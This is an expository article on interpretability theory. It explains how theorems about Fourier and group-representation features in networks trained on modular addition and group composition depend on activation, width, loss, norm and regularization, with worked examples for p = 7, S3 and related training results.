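# How proofs of Fourier and representation features in group arithmetic depend on activation, width, loss and regularization

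## The task, the network and the assumptions at issue

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers, dividing by a fixed number p and keeping the remainder. With p = 7, the inputs and answers run from 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 gives 2. Researchers use the task to study how neural networks arrive at their solutions because it is small enough to write out in full, but trained networks solve it in a way that nobody programmed. After training, each neuron's weights tend to form a wave with a single frequency. Several theorems derive this pattern from the training set-up, but each relies on restrictive assumptions about the network, so it matters how much of the conclusion still holds when an assumption fails.

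Experiments preceded the proofs. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers (the architecture behind language models) often began to answer unseen questions correctly long after they had memorised the training examples, an effect called "grokking". Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed a transformer trained on addition modulo 113 and found that it converted numbers into sines and cosines of a few frequencies and then added angles. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found the counterpart of those frequencies in networks trained on seven finite groups, although which ones a network used varied with the random seed.

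### From clocks to groups

A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set, an identity element that leaves every element unchanged, and an inverse for each element. The numbers 0 to p − 1 form a cyclic group under addition modulo p. In the group composition task, a network receives two elements a and b of a finite group and must predict their product ab. Modular addition is the case where the group is cyclic.

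In some groups, the order in which two elements are combined affects the result. The smallest such group is S3, which consists of the six ways of rearranging three objects. Starting from red, green, blue, swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives green, blue, red. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives blue, red, green.

There are 49 possible questions for p = 7 and 12,769 for p = 113. Training on the full table means training on all of them.

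### The network

Each input arrives as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the position of the element. Multiplying such a vector by a list of weights just looks up one entry, so a neuron comes down to three lists of numbers, u, v and w, with one entry per group element. The neuron adds u(a) and v(b), applies an activation function σ to the sum, and contributes the result, multiplied by w(c), to the score of each candidate answer c. Over all neurons i,

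score(c) = Σᵢ σ(uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b)) · wᵢ(c),

and the network's answer is the c with the highest score. There are no bias terms. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, use this form with the quadratic activation σ(x) = x². The usual activation in practice is ReLU, max(x, 0).

Other papers write the same network differently. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) joins the two one-hot vectors into one input of length 2p. The network is equivalent because each row of the first weight matrix splits into a u half and a v half. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) change the mathematics by giving both inputs the same list, u = v. This suits addition, where a + b = b + a, but cannot work for S3, where the order of the inputs matters. Their later paper on general groups, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral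 Representations for Group Composition* (2026), therefore keeps two lists.

### Frequencies and irreducible representations

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of p numbers as a sum of waves. For a list f, the coefficient at frequency k is

f̂(k) = Σₐ f(a) · exp(−2πi·ka/p), with a running from 0 to p − 1.

The coefficient at k = 0 is the sum of the list's entries and gives its constant part. For real numbers, the coefficients at k and p − k are complex conjugates, and together they describe a single wave A·cos(2πka/p + φ) with size A and phase φ. An odd p therefore leaves (p − 1)/2 distinct non-constant frequencies, or three when p = 7. Any list of real weights can be written exactly as a constant plus a sum of these waves.

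A list's dominant-frequency share measures how mixed it is. The share is the fraction of the list's non-constant energy (the squared sizes of the waves) at the strongest frequency. A pure cosine has a share of 1. A list with a single spike and zeros elsewhere has equal energy at each non-constant frequency. For p = 7 there are three such frequencies, so its share is one third.

For a general group, irreducible representations replace the waves. A representation assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying matrices reproduces the group's own rule. It is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits all the matrices into smaller blocks at once. S3 has a representation by 3×3 matrices that permute three coordinates, but it is reducible because every permutation leaves the direction (1, 1, 1) unchanged. Removing that direction leaves a representation by 2×2 matrices, the three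 rotations and three reflections of an equilateral triangle, which is irreducible. S3 has two more irreducible representations, both made of single numbers. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every element, and the sign representation assigns +1 to the rotations and −1 to the reflections.

The squared dimensions always add up to the size of the group, here 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The Fourier transform on S3 therefore turns a list of six weights into one number for the trivial representation, one for the sign representation, and a 2×2 matrix of coefficients for the triangle representation. On the cyclic group, the transform gives the ordinary frequencies, where frequency k is the representation that sends a to a rotation of the plane by 2πka/p. Over the complex numbers, this representation splits into a conjugate pair of one-dimensional ones, so the number of representations can differ between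 papers that describe the same waves.

### Why squaring helps

Expand what a quadratic neuron computes:

(u(a) + v(b))² = u(a)² + v(b)² + 2u(a)v(b).

Only the cross term 2u(a)v(b) depends on both inputs jointly, and the task is impossible without some joint dependence. Suppose every score were the sum of a part depending on a and c and a part depending on b and c. Then, summed over all pairs (a, b), the scores of the correct answer a + b would equal the scores of the wrong answer a + b + 1, because with either input fixed, both answers run through every possible value of c as the other input varies. The correct answer therefore could not score higher than the wrong one for every pair.

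Now put in cosines. Write ω for 2πk/p and let

u(a) = cos(ωa + φ), v(b) = cos(ωb + ψ), w(c) = cos(ωc + χ).

A product of two cosines is half the sum of the cosines of the sum and of the difference of their angles, so

2u(a)v(b) = cos(ω(a+b) + φ + ψ) + cos(ω(a−b) + φ − ψ).

The sum a + b has appeared. Multiplying its cosine by w(c) gives

½cos(ω(a+b−c) + φ + ψ − χ) + ½cos(ω(a+b+c) + φ + ψ + χ).

If the output phase χ equals φ + ψ, the phases in the a+b−c term cancel, leaving ½cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), which is largest exactly when c is the right answer. An error in χ shifts this peak. For p = 7 and k = 1, an error of a seventh of a turn (about 51.4 degrees) moves it to a neighbouring answer.

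The neuron also produces eight unwanted terms. With χ = φ + ψ they are:

- cos(ωc + φ + ψ), from the constant parts of the two squares;
- ½cos(ω(a+b+c) + 2φ + 2ψ), left over from the useful product;
- ½cos(ω(a−b+c) + 2φ) and ½cos(ω(b−a+c) + 2ψ), from the difference a − b;
- ¼cos(ω(2a−c) + φ − ψ), ¼cos(ω(2b−c) + ψ − φ), and two more quarter-size terms in 2a+c and 2b+c, from the squares.

Together they can outweigh the signal. For example, with p = 7, k = 1, all phases zero and the input 2 + 3, u(2) = −0.223 and v(3) = −0.901. The square of their sum is 1.262, so the neuron gives each candidate answer c a score of 1.262 cos(2πc/7). This score is highest for c = 0 and is only −0.281 for the correct answer, c = 5.

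But each of the eight unwanted terms contains a phase and the useful one does not, so summing over neurons with different phases can cancel the unwanted terms while the useful one adds up. Sixteen neurons are enough to cancel them exactly at one frequency, if φ and ψ take every combination of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The sum is then 8·cos(2πk(a+b−c)/7). Covering k = 1, 2 and 3 this way takes 48 neurons.

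| Answer c | One neuron, k = 1, phases 0 | 16 neurons, k = 1 | 48 neurons, k = 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 | −1.78 | −4 |
| 1 | 0.79 | −7.21 | −4 |
| 2 | −0.28 | −7.21 | −4 |
| 3 | −1.14 | −1.78 | −4 |
| 4 | −1.14 | 4.99 | −4 |
| 5 (correct) | −0.28 | 8.00 | 24 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 4.99 | −4 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer, with a lead of 3 over the runners-up. Using all three frequencies raises the lead to 28. Tripling the neurons at k = 1 instead would raise it only to 9, because the scores for answers 4 and 6 would grow along with the score for 5.

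With shared input weights, φ and ψ are equal, and the phases drop out of the terms in 2a−c and 2b−c, so averaging over phases can no longer remove those terms. He and colleagues calculate that such a network has secondary peaks at the wrong answers 2a and 2b, but these are only about half as high as the peak at the correct answer, so the network still answers correctly.

The same mechanism works in S3, with matrices in place of angles. Each entry of the matrix product ρ(a)ρ(b) is a sum of products of one entry from each factor, and the cross term supplies such products. Chughtai and colleagues found that the scores in their networks followed the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹), which for the cyclic group is 2cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p). For the triangle representation of S3, the trace is 2 at the correct answer, −1 at two wrong ones and 0 at the other three. Doubling this trace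 and adding the sign representation gives scores of 5 for the correct answer and −1 for each of the others.

### Four predictions

This shows that cosines can solve the task, but not that a trained network must use them. The quadratic network has other solutions. Since (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy, two neurons whose input weights are nonzero only at a for the first input and b for the second can together detect the pair (a, b), and 2p² such neurons can memorise the whole table without favouring any frequency. Morwani and colleagues also note that the quadratic network has perfect solutions that are not sparse in Fourier space. A feature theorem is a proof that the weights of a network solving the task must have a stated Fourier or representation structure, or will acquire it under training. Four predictions recur in these theorems.

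1. Single-frequency neurons. All three weight lists of a neuron are cosines of one shared frequency, or, in a general group, lie in one irreducible representation. Mixing has a visible cost in the cross term: a product such as cos(2πka/p)·cos(2πla/p), with a replaced by b in the second factor, never yields a function of a + b when k and l are different frequencies.
2. Phase alignment. The output phase is the sum of the two input phases, χ = φ + ψ, or twice the input phase when the input weights are shared.
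3. Full coverage. Every non-trivial frequency or irreducible representation belongs to at least one neuron. This concerns the whole network and can fail while every single neuron is perfectly pure, as in the 16-neuron column above.
4. Rank-one coefficients, for non-commutative groups. A neuron tuned to the triangle representation of S3 could have any 2×2 matrix of coefficients. The prediction is that the matrix has rank one, so that it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

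The fourth comes from He and colleagues' paper on general groups, where the output coefficient matrix is also a positive multiple of the product of the two input matrices. This is the matrix form of phase alignment, since multiplying two complex numbers adds their phases. In a commutative group, the coefficients are single numbers, so the rank condition imposes no constraint.

### The assumptions

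*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation addressed to mathematicians, specifies nearly the whole setup when posing the question of which representations a network ends up using: the group, one hidden layer of a given width, random Gaussian starting weights, cross-entropy with weight decay, and gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. This precision is warranted because *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) constructs starting weights from which a single ReLU neuron, trained on the full table without weight decay, becomes inactive on every input after a finite time. Its weights then stop changing, with their energy spread equally over all frequencies.

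The most common restriction is the quadratic activation, which gives a clean cross term and few leftover terms, as the expansion above shows. ReLU equals x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part is purely additive, so the dependence on a + b must come from |x|/2, which also produces multiples of the neuron's frequency. Cosine weights still suffice. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with such weights, independent random input phases and aligned output phases gives the right answer with probability tending to one as the width grows. This result does not establish whether training reaches such a network.

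In a network with one hidden layer, a single activation has to produce the product of the two inputs. A deeper network can compute the product in stages, and a transformer can compute part of it in its attention layers, so less can be concluded about any individual neuron. Width matters most for covering all the frequencies. A network with fewer than (p − 1)/2 neurons cannot have a separate single-frequency neuron for each frequency, and the margin theorem of Morwani and colleagues requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 24 for p = 7.

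The loss is the quantity that training reduces. Cross-entropy turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total of the exponentials, then takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. With seven equal scores it is ln 7, about 1.95. For the 16-neuron network in the table it is about 0.09, and for the 48-neuron network about 4 × 10⁻¹². Cross-entropy never reaches zero, and once every answer is right, scaling up all the scores lowers it further, so the weights have no natural size to settle at. Squared loss is the sum of squared differences between the scores and a target that is 1 at the correct answer and 0 elsewhere. It penalizes scores that overshoot the target as much as scores that fall short, so it does fix the size. Arguments that rely on ever-growing weights therefore don't apply to squared loss.

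A regularizer restrains that growth. The standard one is weight decay, which shrinks all weights steadily during training. For plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of their squares. The equivalence fails for Adam-type optimizers because they rescale the step for each weight separately. Some theorems use a different penalty, chosen to fit the quadratic activation, and some use none.

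Starting weights matter only in theorems that follow training over time. A theorem about the best possible network does not need them, but it also does not guarantee that training finds that network. Proofs about training usually begin from small random weights or small outputs, where the network assigns nearly equal probability to every answer and the equations simplify. One-hot encoding is a related choice, because a one-hot vector has equal energy at all frequencies and so gives none of them an initial advantage. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) uses a more general encoding, and a quadratic network then learns the representations one at a time, in an order set by the encoding's Fourier coefficients.

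The last assumption is that the network trains on the full table of input pairs. Different frequencies k and l are then orthogonal, meaning that cos(2πka/p)·cos(2πla/p) sums to zero over all p values of a. Proofs use this to treat each frequency separately. If some pairs are missing, the cancellation is no longer exact and the frequencies interfere. The experiments that prompted the theorems did leave out pairs, because grokking concerns performance on questions the network has not seen. Nanda and colleagues trained their main model on 30% of the table.

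## Theorems about the network with the largest margin

A network's margin is the correct answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score, taken at the input where this difference is smallest. Doubling all the weights of the quadratic network multiplies every score by eight, so margins are only comparable between networks whose weights have the same norm. Morwani and colleagues limit this norm and work out which networks have the largest margin. Under their conditions, all of these networks consist of single-frequency neurons with aligned phases, and together the neurons cover every frequency.

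Let λᵢ be the Euclidean length of neuron i's weight vector, which consists of all 3p entries of uᵢ, vᵢ and wᵢ. The L2,3 norm of the network is the cube root of Σᵢ λᵢ³. Dividing the margin by Σᵢ λᵢ³ gives the normalized margin, which is the margin the network would have if its weights were rescaled to give it norm 1.

The theorem for modular addition (their Theorem 7) assumes an odd prime p, one hidden layer with quadratic activation and no biases, at least 4(p − 1) neurons, and a margin taken over the full table. The largest possible normalized margin is then

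γ* = √(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)).

Every network that reaches it has two properties:

- In each neuron, u, v and w are cosines of one shared frequency and equal amplitude, and the output phase is the sum of the two input phases.
- Each of the frequencies 1 to (p − 1)/2 belongs to at least one neuron.

For p = 7, the formula gives a largest normalized margin of 0.0171. The 48-neuron network from the table in the previous section reaches this value. Its margin is 28 and each neuron has squared length 3 · 7/2 = 10.5, so its normalized margin is 28/(48 · 10.5^1.5) = 0.0171. The 16-neuron network with a single frequency reaches only 0.0055. For p = 71, the size that Morwani and colleagues used in their experiments, the theorem requires 280 neurons and the largest normalized margin is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴.

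### From the worst input to a single neuron

Which input is the worst, and which wrong answer comes closest there, depends on all the neurons at once. The proof avoids this by moving to a simpler quantity that is never smaller than the margin. In place of the highest wrong score it takes the average of the p − 1 wrong scores, and in place of the worst input it takes the average over all p² inputs. Call the result the average margin. (The same quantity turns up in the early phase of cross-entropy training from small weights.)

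Any weighting of the inputs gives an upper bound on the margin. Equal weights are a natural guess because the addition table looks the same from every input, and the end of the proof confirms it.

The network's average margin is the sum of its neurons' average margins, because averaging is linear and each score is a sum of one contribution per neuron. This step requires a single hidden layer, and it reduces a problem about 280 interacting neurons to a problem about one neuron.

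Now expand the square for that one neuron. The terms u(a)²w(c) and v(b)²w(c) each involve only one of the two inputs, so by the argument of the previous section they favour neither correct nor wrong answers on average, and they drop out. What remains is the cross term 2u(a)v(b)w(c), and after a Fourier transform of the three lists its average margin is

2/((p − 1)p²) · Σ û(j)·v̂(j)·ŵ(−j), with j running over all nonzero frequencies.

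Before averaging, the expression contains a product for every combination of a frequency in u, a frequency in v and a frequency in w. Averaging over a removes the products in which the frequencies of u and w don't match, and averaging over b does the same for v and w, so only products of three matching frequencies remain. The constant part, j = 0, disappears because it raises the outputs for correct and wrong answers equally.

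This argument relies on two assumptions. Because the activation is quadratic, the only term that depends on both inputs is a single product of u and v. The mismatched frequencies cancel exactly because the table includes every input pair. If some pairs were missing, products such as û(1)·v̂(2)·ŵ(−3) would stay in the sum.

### Why the budget goes to one frequency

Pairing the conjugate coefficients at j and −j leaves one term per wave:

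4/((p − 1)p²) · Σ |û(j)|·|v̂(j)|·|ŵ(j)|·cos(φⱼ + ψⱼ − χⱼ), with j from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

Here φⱼ, ψⱼ and χⱼ are the phases of the three lists at frequency j. Changing the phases doesn't change the length of a weight vector, which depends only on the sizes of its waves. The best neuron therefore has phase alignment, meaning χⱼ = φⱼ + ψⱼ at every frequency where it has any energy.

The neuron's length limits the sizes of its Fourier coefficients. Let zⱼ = |û(j)|² + |v̂(j)|² + |ŵ(j)|² be the neuron's energy at frequency j. For a given zⱼ, the product of the three sizes is largest when they are equal, which gives (zⱼ/3)^(3/2). For a neuron of length 1, the energies zⱼ add up to at most p/2. So the problem is to maximize Σ zⱼ^(3/2) for a fixed Σ zⱼ.

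Because the exponent is greater than 1, splitting the energy between frequencies always gives less than putting it all on one. Two equal halves give 2 · (1/2)^(3/2), or about 0.71, of what one frequency gives, and r equal parts give 1/√r. Putting all the energy on one frequency gives exactly γ*, with each list a cosine of amplitude √(2/(3p)).

This also explains why the memorising network of the previous section does not have the largest margin. Its spikes spread their energy equally over 35 frequencies when p = 71, so each of its neurons achieves at most 1/√35 of the best average margin. The network answers every question correctly, but its normalized margin is at most 7.8 × 10⁻⁵, about a sixth of the maximum.

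### Making every input tie

A neuron of length λᵢ with the best shape has average margin λᵢ³γ*, since scores grow with the cube of the weights. Under the budget Σᵢ λᵢ³ = 1, a network of any width therefore has average margin at most γ*. Its true margin is the worst case, so it is also at most γ*. The remaining step is to find a network that reaches this bound. Its true margin must equal its average margin, so all inputs must have the same margin, and at each input all wrong answers must have the same score.

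The construction pairs neurons as the memorising network does, so that each pair computes the product of three cosines or sines. Writing ω for 2πk/p, the function cos(ω(a + b − c)) is a sum of four such products:

cos ωa · cos ωb · cos ωc − sin ωa · sin ωb · cos ωc + sin ωa · cos ωb · sin ωc + cos ωa · sin ωb · sin ωc.

That takes eight neurons, all with the best shape. Repeating this for all (p − 1)/2 frequencies with equal weight takes 4(p − 1) neurons. The cosines then add up to (p − 1)/2 at the correct answer and −1/2 at every wrong one, so the correct answer leads every wrong answer by the same amount on every input.

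The proof uses the width assumption only here, to guarantee enough neurons for the construction. A width of 4(p − 1) is sufficient but larger than necessary. Six neurons per frequency also work if neuron t, for t from 0 to 5, has input phases of 60t and 240t degrees and an output phase of 300t degrees, because all eight unwanted terms listed in the previous section then cancel. This reduces the width to 3(p − 1), or 210 for p = 71. No network with fewer than (p − 1)/2 neurons can reach γ*. For a network too narrow to reach γ*, the proof gives an upper bound on the margin but no information about the weights.

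Once one network reaches the upper bound γ*, the properties of every other network with that normalized margin follow. In each of these networks, the worst-case margin and the average margin both equal γ*. Every neuron with nonzero weights must then have the best shape, since any other shape would pull the average below γ*. The margin must also be the same for all inputs and all wrong answers.

The network must use every frequency because the wrong answers tie. If all wrong answers tie at every input, the score of answer c is F(a, b), plus a fixed amount when c = a + b. Because this extra term is nonzero only when c = a + b, the scores must have a nonzero Fourier coefficient at the combination (j, j, −j) of frequencies in a, b and c, for every j from 1 to (p − 1)/2. A neuron of frequency k contributes to this coefficient only when j = k, so each of these frequencies must appear in at least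 one neuron.

Exact purity is guaranteed only for networks that reach γ* exactly, but the same inequalities limit how impure a nearly optimal network can be. If a neuron's dominant frequency holds a fraction s of its energy, the neuron's average margin is at most √s times the best possible for a neuron. In a network with 99% of the maximum margin, the average of s over neurons, weighted by λᵢ³, must therefore be at least 0.99², or about 0.98. Small neurons may be much less pure because they have little weight in this average.

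### Why the norm has an exponent of three

Most training uses the ordinary norm, the square root of Σᵢ λᵢ². Morwani and colleagues chose the L2,3 norm because its exponent of 3 matches the homogeneity degree of the network. A collection of best-shaped neurons has average margin γ* · Σᵢ λᵢ³, and fixing the L2,3 norm fixes this sum, so the average margin does not depend on how the weight is spread across neurons. One large neuron and 280 small ones have the same average margin, so the proof can choose the spread that gives every input the same margin.

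With the ordinary budget Σᵢ λᵢ² = 1, the sum Σᵢ λᵢ³ is largest when a single neuron has all the weight. But a single neuron gives wrong answers, as the example of 2 + 3 modulo 7 showed. No network therefore attains the upper bound from the average margin, and we can't use that bound to infer anything about the networks that do have the largest margin. The arguments for full coverage and purity both fail as a result.

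Changing the norm can reverse which of two networks is better. For example, when p = 71, the network from the proof has a smaller alternative that uses the same blocks of eight neurons at only five frequencies (1, 5, 14, 17 and 25). Its five cosines add up to 5 at the correct answer and to at most 1.69 at any wrong one, so it also answers every question correctly.

| Network for p = 71 | Normalized margin, L2,3 norm | Normalized margin, ordinary norm |
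|---|---|---|
| 35 frequencies, 280 neurons | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 frequencies, 40 neurons | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

Under the ordinary norm, the network with five frequencies has a margin about 1.7 times as large, so an even spread over all frequencies, which is optimal for the cubic norm, is not optimal for the ordinary one. The best network under the ordinary norm may still use every frequency, because very small neurons at the other 30 might raise the margin a little.

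For ReLU, by contrast, the step that combines neurons would work with standard weight decay, but the optimization of a single neuron fails. A bias-free ReLU network with one hidden layer has homogeneity degree 2, so the matching norm is the ordinary L2 norm. The single-neuron step fails because max(u(a) + v(b), 0) does not expand into a few products. Its Fourier coefficients depend on all the frequencies in u and v together, so the average margin no longer splits into one term per frequency, and the argument that spreading energy across frequencies lowers the margin no longer applies. In the ReLU networks that Morwani and colleagues trained, neurons were strongly dominated by one frequency but also contained others.

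### Groups with real representations

Morwani and colleagues extend the argument to finite groups whose irreducible representations can all be written with real matrices (their Theorem 9). The symmetric groups, which consist of all the ways of rearranging n objects, have this property. Let d be the dimension of a representation, and let all sums run over the non-trivial irreducible representations. With quadratic activation, the L2,3 norm, the full table and at least 2Σd³ neurons, the largest normalized margin for a group G with |G| elements is

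γ* = 2 / (3√(3|G|) · Σd^2.5),

provided that the group meets a further condition described below. Each neuron of an optimal network then has all its weights in one non-trivial representation, and every non-trivial representation has at least one neuron. S3 has non-trivial representations of dimension 1 and 2, so the required width is 2(1 + 8) = 18. S5, with 120 elements, has dimensions 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and needs 1,190 neurons.

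The width comes from the same construction as before. The trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹ is a sum of d³ products of three matrix entries, and the construction uses two neurons for each product.

The proof also determines the form of the coefficient matrices, which is not part of the theorem's statement. Within one representation, let A, B and C be the coefficient matrices of u, v and w. The average margin is proportional to the trace of ABCᵀ. For fixed total energy, this trace is largest only when A and B have rank one and C is a positive multiple of AB. These conditions are the rank-one prediction and the matrix form of phase alignment, respectively.

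In the group case, the largest average margin a neuron can have is no longer the same for every representation. If all wrong answers count equally in the average, the best neuron for a representation of dimension d has an average margin proportional to 1/√d. In S3, the best margins for the sign and triangle representations are therefore in the ratio 1 to 0.71. But the sign representation takes the same value on the identity and the rotations, so no network built from it alone can solve the task, and again no network attains the upper bound.

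The remedy is to give wrong answers unequal weights. The weight of a wrong answer c depends on the conjugacy class of abc⁻¹, the element by which c differs from the correct answer. In a symmetric group, an element's class is given by its cycle pattern. Besides the identity, S3 has three swaps, which form one class, and two rotations, which form another. If each answer that is off by a swap has weight 0.150 and each one off by a rotation has weight 0.275, the weights add up to 1 and the two representations tie.

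Negative weights would ruin the argument, since a weighted average with negative weights can exceed the highest wrong score. The further condition makes sure that none occur. It says that for every class C other than the identity,

Σ d^1.5 · χ(C) < 0,

where χ(C), the character, is the trace of the representation's matrix for any element of the class. For S3 this takes two lines:

- Swaps: the sign representation has trace −1 and the triangle representation has trace 0, so the sum is −1.
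- Rotations: the traces are 1 and −1, so the sum is 1 − 2^1.5, or about −1.83.

Morwani and colleagues state that the condition holds for the symmetric groups up to S5. It holds only narrowly in S5, where the sum for permutations that move all five objects in one cycle is 1 − 8 − 8 + 14.70, or about −0.30.

A weaker version of the theorem can apply to groups that fail the condition. It requires a subset of representations and an equally large subset of classes for which the ties can still be arranged with non-negative weights, and no representation or class outside these subsets can do better. If such subsets exist, every neuron of an optimal network still lies in a single representation, but only representations in the chosen subset appear.

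This theorem doesn't cover cyclic groups with more than two elements, because their frequencies form complex conjugate pairs. The theorem for modular addition covers them when p is an odd prime, though its proof uses only that p is odd. When p is even, the wave with frequency p/2 alternates between +1 and −1 and is its own conjugate. Under equal weights, the best neuron for this frequency beats those for the other frequencies by a factor of √2, the same problem that the sign representation causes.

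### More than two inputs

*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the theorem for modular addition from two inputs to k. The network predicts a₁ + … + a_k modulo p. Each neuron looks up one weight for each input, adds these weights and raises the sum to the power k, so the activation is a cube for three inputs and a fourth power for four.

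The power has to keep pace because the task needs a term that multiplies all k inputs together. When the power k is expanded, every other term leaves out at least one input. Averaging over the missing input turns the output weight into its mean, and the term drops out of the average margin just as u(a)² did. The homogeneity degree is now k + 1, so the matching norm is L2,k+1. With at least 2^(2k−2) · (p − 1) neurons, the largest normalized margin is

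γ* = 2 · k! / ((2k + 2)^((k+1)/2) · (p − 1) · p^((k−1)/2)),

and optimal networks again have single-frequency neurons, output phases equal to the sum of all k input phases, and full coverage. Setting k = 2 recovers the earlier theorem.

Maximizing the margin favors a single frequency more strongly as k grows. The quantity to maximize is now Σ zⱼ^((k+1)/2), so an equal split over two frequencies keeps 71% of the average margin for k = 2 but only 35% for k = 4. The bound on width also grows with k, because writing the cosine of a sum of k inputs as products takes 2^k products per frequency, and each product takes 2^(k−1) neurons. For k = 4 and p = 47, the bound is 2,944 neurons, though Li and colleagues note that it may not be the tightest possible.

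### Whether training finds these networks

Morwani and colleagues connect their theorems to training through a result in *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018). The result applies to homogeneous networks that can answer every training question correctly. Wei and colleagues prove that if such a network minimizes the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the size of its weights, measured in any norm, its normalized margin approaches the largest possible value as the strength of the penalty goes to zero.

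This happens because cross-entropy falls exponentially with the margin. When the penalty is weak, the weights at the minimum are large, and the loss is roughly exp(−γS), where γ is the normalized margin and S is the norm of the weights raised to the homogeneity degree. If the table's two networks for p = 71, measured in the L2,3 norm, are both scaled to S = 50,000, the one with all 35 frequencies has a loss of about 10⁻¹⁰ and the one with five has a loss of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The penalty is the same for both, so the network with 35 frequencies, which has the larger margin, also has the lower regularized loss.

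The theorem applies to the trained network's features only under three conditions. First, the penalty must use the L2,3 norm. With ordinary weight decay, the limit is the largest margin under the ordinary norm, and nobody has used this method to characterize the networks that attain it for quadratic activation. Second, the penalty's strength must approach zero. At a fixed strength, the margin only comes close to the maximum, and the neurons need only be nearly pure. Third, training must find the global minimum. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent does so in polynomial time, but only for infinitely wide networks whose neurons are smooth and have homogeneity degree 2. Their result therefore does not cover quadratic neurons, which have degree 3 when output weights are included, or ReLU neurons, which are not smooth.

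The best general result without any penalty is weaker. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) studies gradient flow on cross-entropy and similar losses, once the loss is low enough that every training answer is correct. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. The weights grow without limit, though only like the cube root of log t for a network of degree 3, where t is the training time. Their direction can settle only at stationary points of the margin problem. The result also covers ordinary gradient descent with small steps when the network is smooth, as with quadratic activation.

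This differs from the theorem for modular addition in two ways. First, unpenalized training gives rise to the ordinary norm, for which full coverage is unproved. Second, a stationary point need not be a maximum. Small changes to the weights at such a point don't improve the margin to first order, but a quite different network may have a much larger margin. Lyu and Li remark that, without further assumptions on the network, it is easy to construct cases where gradient descent misses the global maximum.

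Modular addition has stationary points without any Fourier structure. One example is the memorising network with 2p² neurons, modified by subtracting from each spike its mean so that the entries of every weight list add up to zero. The margin is still the same for every input and every wrong answer. If all these cases are weighted equally, the gradient of the margin with respect to each neuron points along that neuron's weights, as stationarity requires. Every neuron has its energy spread evenly over all frequencies, so the dominant frequency's share is only 1/35 for p = 71. Such a point is probably unstable, because each neuron could increase its contribution to the margin by shifting energy towards one frequency. Training from random weights is therefore unlikely to end there, although the theorem of Lyu and Li does not exclude it.

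The evidence that training reaches the optimal networks is experimental. Morwani and colleagues trained a quadratic network with 500 neurons on addition modulo 71, using gradient descent and an L2,3 penalty of strength 10⁻⁴. Because the gradient becomes tiny once the answers are right, they doubled the learning rate ten times during training, from 0.05 to 51.2. After 40,000 steps, the normalized margin was close to the theoretical maximum. The dominant-frequency share varied widely across neurons at the start, but by the end it was almost exactly 1 for all of them. All 35 frequencies were present, each in nearly the same number of neurons.

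They repeated the experiment on three symmetric groups, each time with more neurons than the theorem requires.

| Group | Elements | Required width | Width used | Penalty strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 6 | 18 | 30 | 10⁻⁷ |
| S4 | 24 | 126 | 200 | 10⁻⁷ |
| S5 | 120 | 1,190 | 2,000 | 10⁻⁵ |

In all three, the margin approached the predicted value and each neuron ended up in a single representation. Representations of higher dimension had more neurons, as in the construction. S5 is the most demanding of these tests, with 14,400 questions and six non-trivial representations. Training on it used random batches of 1,000 questions per step instead of the whole table. These runs satisfy the assumptions about activation, width and norm, and they suggest that failure to find the global minimum is not a problem in practice in this setting.

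The experiments of Li and colleagues match the conditions of their theorem less closely. They trained networks of exactly the required width for three, four and five inputs, including the one with 2,944 neurons, but on only half of the possible input combinations. Their listed settings also include parameters for AdamW, an optimizer with built-in weight decay, whereas the theorem concerns an L2,k+1 penalty. The trained neurons were still almost perfectly pure and spread nearly evenly over all the frequencies.

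## Theorems about gradient training with cross-entropy

Lyu and Li's result describes late training, after every answer is correct. Other theorems describe the start of training, when the weights are so small that every answer gets nearly the same score. Cross-entropy then reduces to the average margin, which the proof of the margin theorem relied on, and the training equations become simple enough to solve almost completely.

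### Cross-entropy when all scores are small

Write s(c) for the score of answer c on the input (a, b). The cross-entropy of this input is

−s(a + b) + ln Σ exp(s(c)), with c running over all p answers.

When every score is close to zero, exp(s) is close to 1 + s, and the logarithm becomes ln p plus the mean of the p scores. (The next term in the expansion is half their variance.) Adding up the whole table gives

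loss ≈ p² ln p − Σ [s(a + b) − mean score], summed over all inputs (a, b).

The bracket is (p − 1)/p times the difference between the correct score and the average wrong score. Hence

loss ≈ p² ln p − p(p − 1) · (average margin).

He et al. point out in their paper on modular addition that, as long as the scores stay small, lowering the cross-entropy loss is equivalent to raising the average margin.

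The average margin is a sum with one term per neuron, so the gradient for one neuron's weights does not involve any other neuron. Later in training, the neurons interact through the probabilities, which depend on the total scores, but near zero output all probabilities are about 1/p and this interaction is absent. With quadratic activation and the full table, each neuron's term also splits into one term per frequency, as in the margin proof. At this stage, a network with 448 neurons trained on addition modulo 113 therefore behaves like 25,088 separate small systems, one for each neuron-frequency pair.

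### Squared loss near zero

The same expansion works for squared loss. Half the squared loss on one input is ½ − s(a + b) + ½Σ s(c)², and for small scores the last term is negligible. Over the whole table, the two losses become:

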